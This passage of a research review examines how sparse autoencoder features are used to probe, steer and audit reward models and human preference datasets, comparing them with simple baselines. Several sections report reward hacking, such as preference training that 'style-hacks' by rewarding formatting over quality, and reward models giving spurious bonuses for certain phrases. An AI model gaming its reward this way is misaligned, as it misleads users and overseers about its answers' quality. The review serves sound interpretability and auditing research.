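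They imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then scores it on new texts. An SAE probe helps only if adding it to the options raises that final score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would fall slightly.

The harder tests gave little support to the hope that SAEs would do better when data were poor. That hope was based on the idea that features that already match concepts should need less training.

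| Difficulty | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Changed texts | Translations, altered names and similar shifts in 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

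One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate that it misses the phrase in French.

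Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can make an SAE look better than it is. When SAE probes could use every token and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%.

One apparent exception comes from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a vote among three language models contradicted about 25% of the official labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than a logistic regression probe did. This could matter for preference data, which contain many questionable choices. But a coin flip would also beat a probe that had learned the faulty labels perfectly, because it would match the vote on half of the disputed sentences and the probe would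 match it on none. The feature and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

### When the published label picks the feature

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and some of the texts without it were made difficult by using a related word in another sense. The benchmark tested each method on detecting the concept in new texts and, separately, on steering the model to write about it. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept.

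| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Since every concept was the label of a feature, the 0.695 score measures how well features detect what their own labels describe. Using 144 labelled texts to choose the feature, rather than relying on its label, closes about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. So most of the SAE's failure at detection comes from the labels, and the SAE often contains a much better feature for a concept than the one labelled with it.

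This doesn't help an auditor much, because anyone with 144 labelled texts can compute a difference of means without the SAE. The test may also be too easy. Counting words scores 0.914, so the generated texts probably contain telltale words, and a concept such as flattery may not have any.

The steering results apply less directly to reward models because these models don't generate text. The results again show that detecting a concept and changing behaviour require different directions. The linear probe is almost the best detector, but it steers worse than an SAE feature.

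Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the published labels with users' topic tags from Stack Exchange posts, matched tags to features by a version of F1, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. A good match between tag and feature was enough for this result, since also screening features for their effect on the output helped only modestly.

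This is good evidence that better labels make features more useful. It is weaker evidence that SAEs work for a concept someone has chosen, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that the SAE represented well. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler tags than on the published labels. LoRA might also have scored higher on the simpler tags, but its score comes from the original concepts.

Work on known attributes in reward models continues without SAEs. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the reward head to correct for response attributes that researchers list in advance. On a new dataset, it uses only the answers and their scores to choose which attributes to correct, so it doesn't need to know which answers people preferred. It improved on earlier methods across five reward models and three benchmarks. Like Fein and colleagues' projections, it can't correct an attribute that isn't on the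 list.

### Finding preferences nobody listed

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find out what people reward in seven preference datasets. Movva and a colleague, Emma Pierson, also wrote the position paper with Peng, so this is a test by people who expected it to work. The method doesn't look inside a reward model. It works from the answers themselves:

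1. Turn both answers in a pair into vectors with a general-purpose text embedding model, and subtract one from the other. Anything the answers share cancels out.
2. Train an SAE on these differences. It has only 32 features, about four of them active per pair, and each dataset gets its own SAE.
3. Show GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the two answers.
4. On 300 other pairs where the feature is active, ask a smaller model which answer fits the description better. Keep the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature.
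5. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for the difference in length.

Some of the preferences were surprising, and a few alarming. LMArena is a website where users vote on answers from competing chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment contain people's views on value-laden questions. HH is the Anthropic dataset that Riggs and Brinkmann used.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
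|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The datasets also record conflicting preferences. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH. Developers who mix datasets to train one reward model may therefore be giving it conflicting training signals.

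When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs behind the LMArena finding, they saw that users had often voted for toxic content over a correct refusal. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversals and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other parts didn't change significantly.

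### How much do the descriptions predict?

A simple model that uses only the 32 features predicts people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reaches 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features capture 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the embeddings can achieve. So most of the shortfall comes from the embeddings, which lack some information that the reward model uses. That information probably includes whether an answer is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions.

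An AUC of 0.672 is impressive for about four active features per pair, but it measures the features, not their descriptions. As with SARM, shuffling the descriptions would leave it unchanged. The test in step 4 does examine the descriptions, but with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass. Because all 300 pairs activate the feature, the test also can't reveal cases that the feature misses.

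Better evidence comes from 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choice in writing. The explanation matched at least one of the active features' descriptions 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues followed the position paper's recommendation and had a language model judge 10,000 pairs per dataset directly against each description, so those results don't depend on when the feature fires.

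### What preference training does to style

Another way to discover what preferences reward is to learn from preference data which features to raise or lower. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze a chatbot and trained a small add-on (an adapter) that can only raise or lower SAE features. They trained it on preference pairs with a loss similar to Bradley-Terry, without a separate reward model. A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions into "alignment" features, such as those for honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as those for lists and punctuation.

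The adapter increased the share of style features among active features by 155% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 256% in a 9-billion-parameter one. It roughly halved the share of alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to each group of features and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

| Setting | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
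| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

They conclude that good presentation serves as a substitute for quality in training, which they call style-hacking. The last row of the table weakens this conclusion for the larger model, where an adapter that couldn't change the style features still achieved 96% of the original improvement. Style was therefore convenient but not necessary for satisfying the preferences. For the smaller model, the adapter achieved 70% of the original improvement.

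The adapter also cut the larger model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics from 75.7% to zero. Leaving out the style features raised these only to 5.6% and 18.6%. The experiment therefore shows which features can lower this loss, which may differ from what makes a working chatbot's answers popular.

The sorting also depends on the published descriptions, so a bold-type feature labelled "sections highlighting key features" could easily end up outside the style group. And because the researchers chose the two groups in advance, the experiment is closer to testing a suspicion than to discovering an unknown concept.

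### When the contrast finds the wrong difference

Any method that compares winners with losers finds whatever differs between them, which may not be the difference the researcher was looking for. For example, in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, the features separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning, but finished solutions were far more common in the high-reward group. The researchers exposed the problem by training classifiers on the text alone, without the model's activations.

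| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The high-reward texts had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the low-reward texts. All of the high-reward texts closed their reasoning section properly, while 17% of the low-reward texts did not. The researchers conclude that completeness largely explains the separation. That may be too strong, because the three structural cues separate the groups clearly less well than the full text does, with a margin of error of 0.20, and removing the answer formatting barely changes the result. Other differences in vocabulary may be just as important. Either way, the groups can be told apart without an SAE, so the separation is not evidence that the features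 track good reasoning.

The check that Peng and colleagues recommend might not catch this kind of mistake. Suppose a feature for boxed answers gets the name "careful reasoning". If a language model then labels every text for careful reasoning, the careful texts may well turn out to earn more reward, since finished solutions tend to look careful. Labelling the data directly solves the problem of a feature that fires unreliably, but not the problem of a concept that merely occurs alongside the real cause.

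The sustainability result in Community Alignment is a real example. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The description is accurate and the effect is large, but people were probably marking answers down for going off topic. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Testing this would require adding advice about sustainability to answers where it belongs and checking whether the reward falls.

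### Reading the answers and editing them

A reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* objected to Riggs that an auditor can find a reward model's biases without an SAE, which raises the question of whether the features added anything. The auditor can read some high-scoring answers, notice that they are long or often say thank you, then lengthen another answer or add a thank-you and see whether its score rises. The reader said that people at AI companies already work this way and have found strong biases, including the one for length.

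Riggs replied that features suggest ideas and also isolate the effect of an edit. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may accidentally remove the final full stop, which has its own effect on the reward. A list of the features that changed would show this. This is a sensible use of features even when people already know the concept. But Riggs doubted that this method would find all the spurious features in a large dataset, and never ran the comparison.

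*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates reading the data. A language model reads two answers, knowing which one the reward model prefers, and proposes specific reasons for the preference. Each reason is then tested by editing the answers. If the reason is right, adding the property to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward.

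GPT-4o's guesses passed both tests only 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. If each edit had an even chance of moving the reward in the right direction, 25% would pass by luck. Some correct guesses may have failed because the edit was clumsy, but explanations based only on reading are clearly unreliable. He and colleagues then trained smaller models, first to imitate GPT-4o's guesses and then to favour their own guesses that passed both tests over those that didn't. The trained models' guesses passed both tests 38 to 48% of the time. The researchers compared their method with GPT-4o and an older method based on a fixed list of attributes, but not with SAE features.

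Movva and colleagues come closest to directly comparing features with reading the data. They test their SAE method against *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), in which a language model reads preference data and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The SAE method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the votes against refusals on LMArena, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed. However, they mention another method, which prompts language models and clusters their output, that also found LMArena's votes to be at odds with safety, so reading the data can reveal the problem if it is organised well.

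The SAE's advantage should be greatest for preferences that readers overlook, but a dictionary of 32 features is poorly suited to finding them. With four features active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair in eight. A careful reader is also most likely to notice differences that are this common. A bias that appears in one pair in a thousand would probably not get a feature. When Movva and colleagues tried larger dictionaries, the features became more redundant and harder to interpret, with little gain in accuracy, though capturing a rare bias would hardly change average accuracy.

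Features inside the reward model can reveal bonuses that methods based only on preference data would miss. The bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" came from a phrase that the assistant in HH probably never uses. Reading the HH answers would be unlikely to suggest it, but Riggs found it by starting from the features.

A fair test would use a reward model with several planted biases, some common, some rare and some triggered only by text outside the training data. One team would get the SAE features and another only the answers and their scores. Both would have the same language-model budget and number of guesses, and would have to confirm their guesses by editing new answers. None of these studies ran such a test, so the claim that features beat a well-organised reading of the data rests mainly on the comparison with *Inverse Constitutional AI*.
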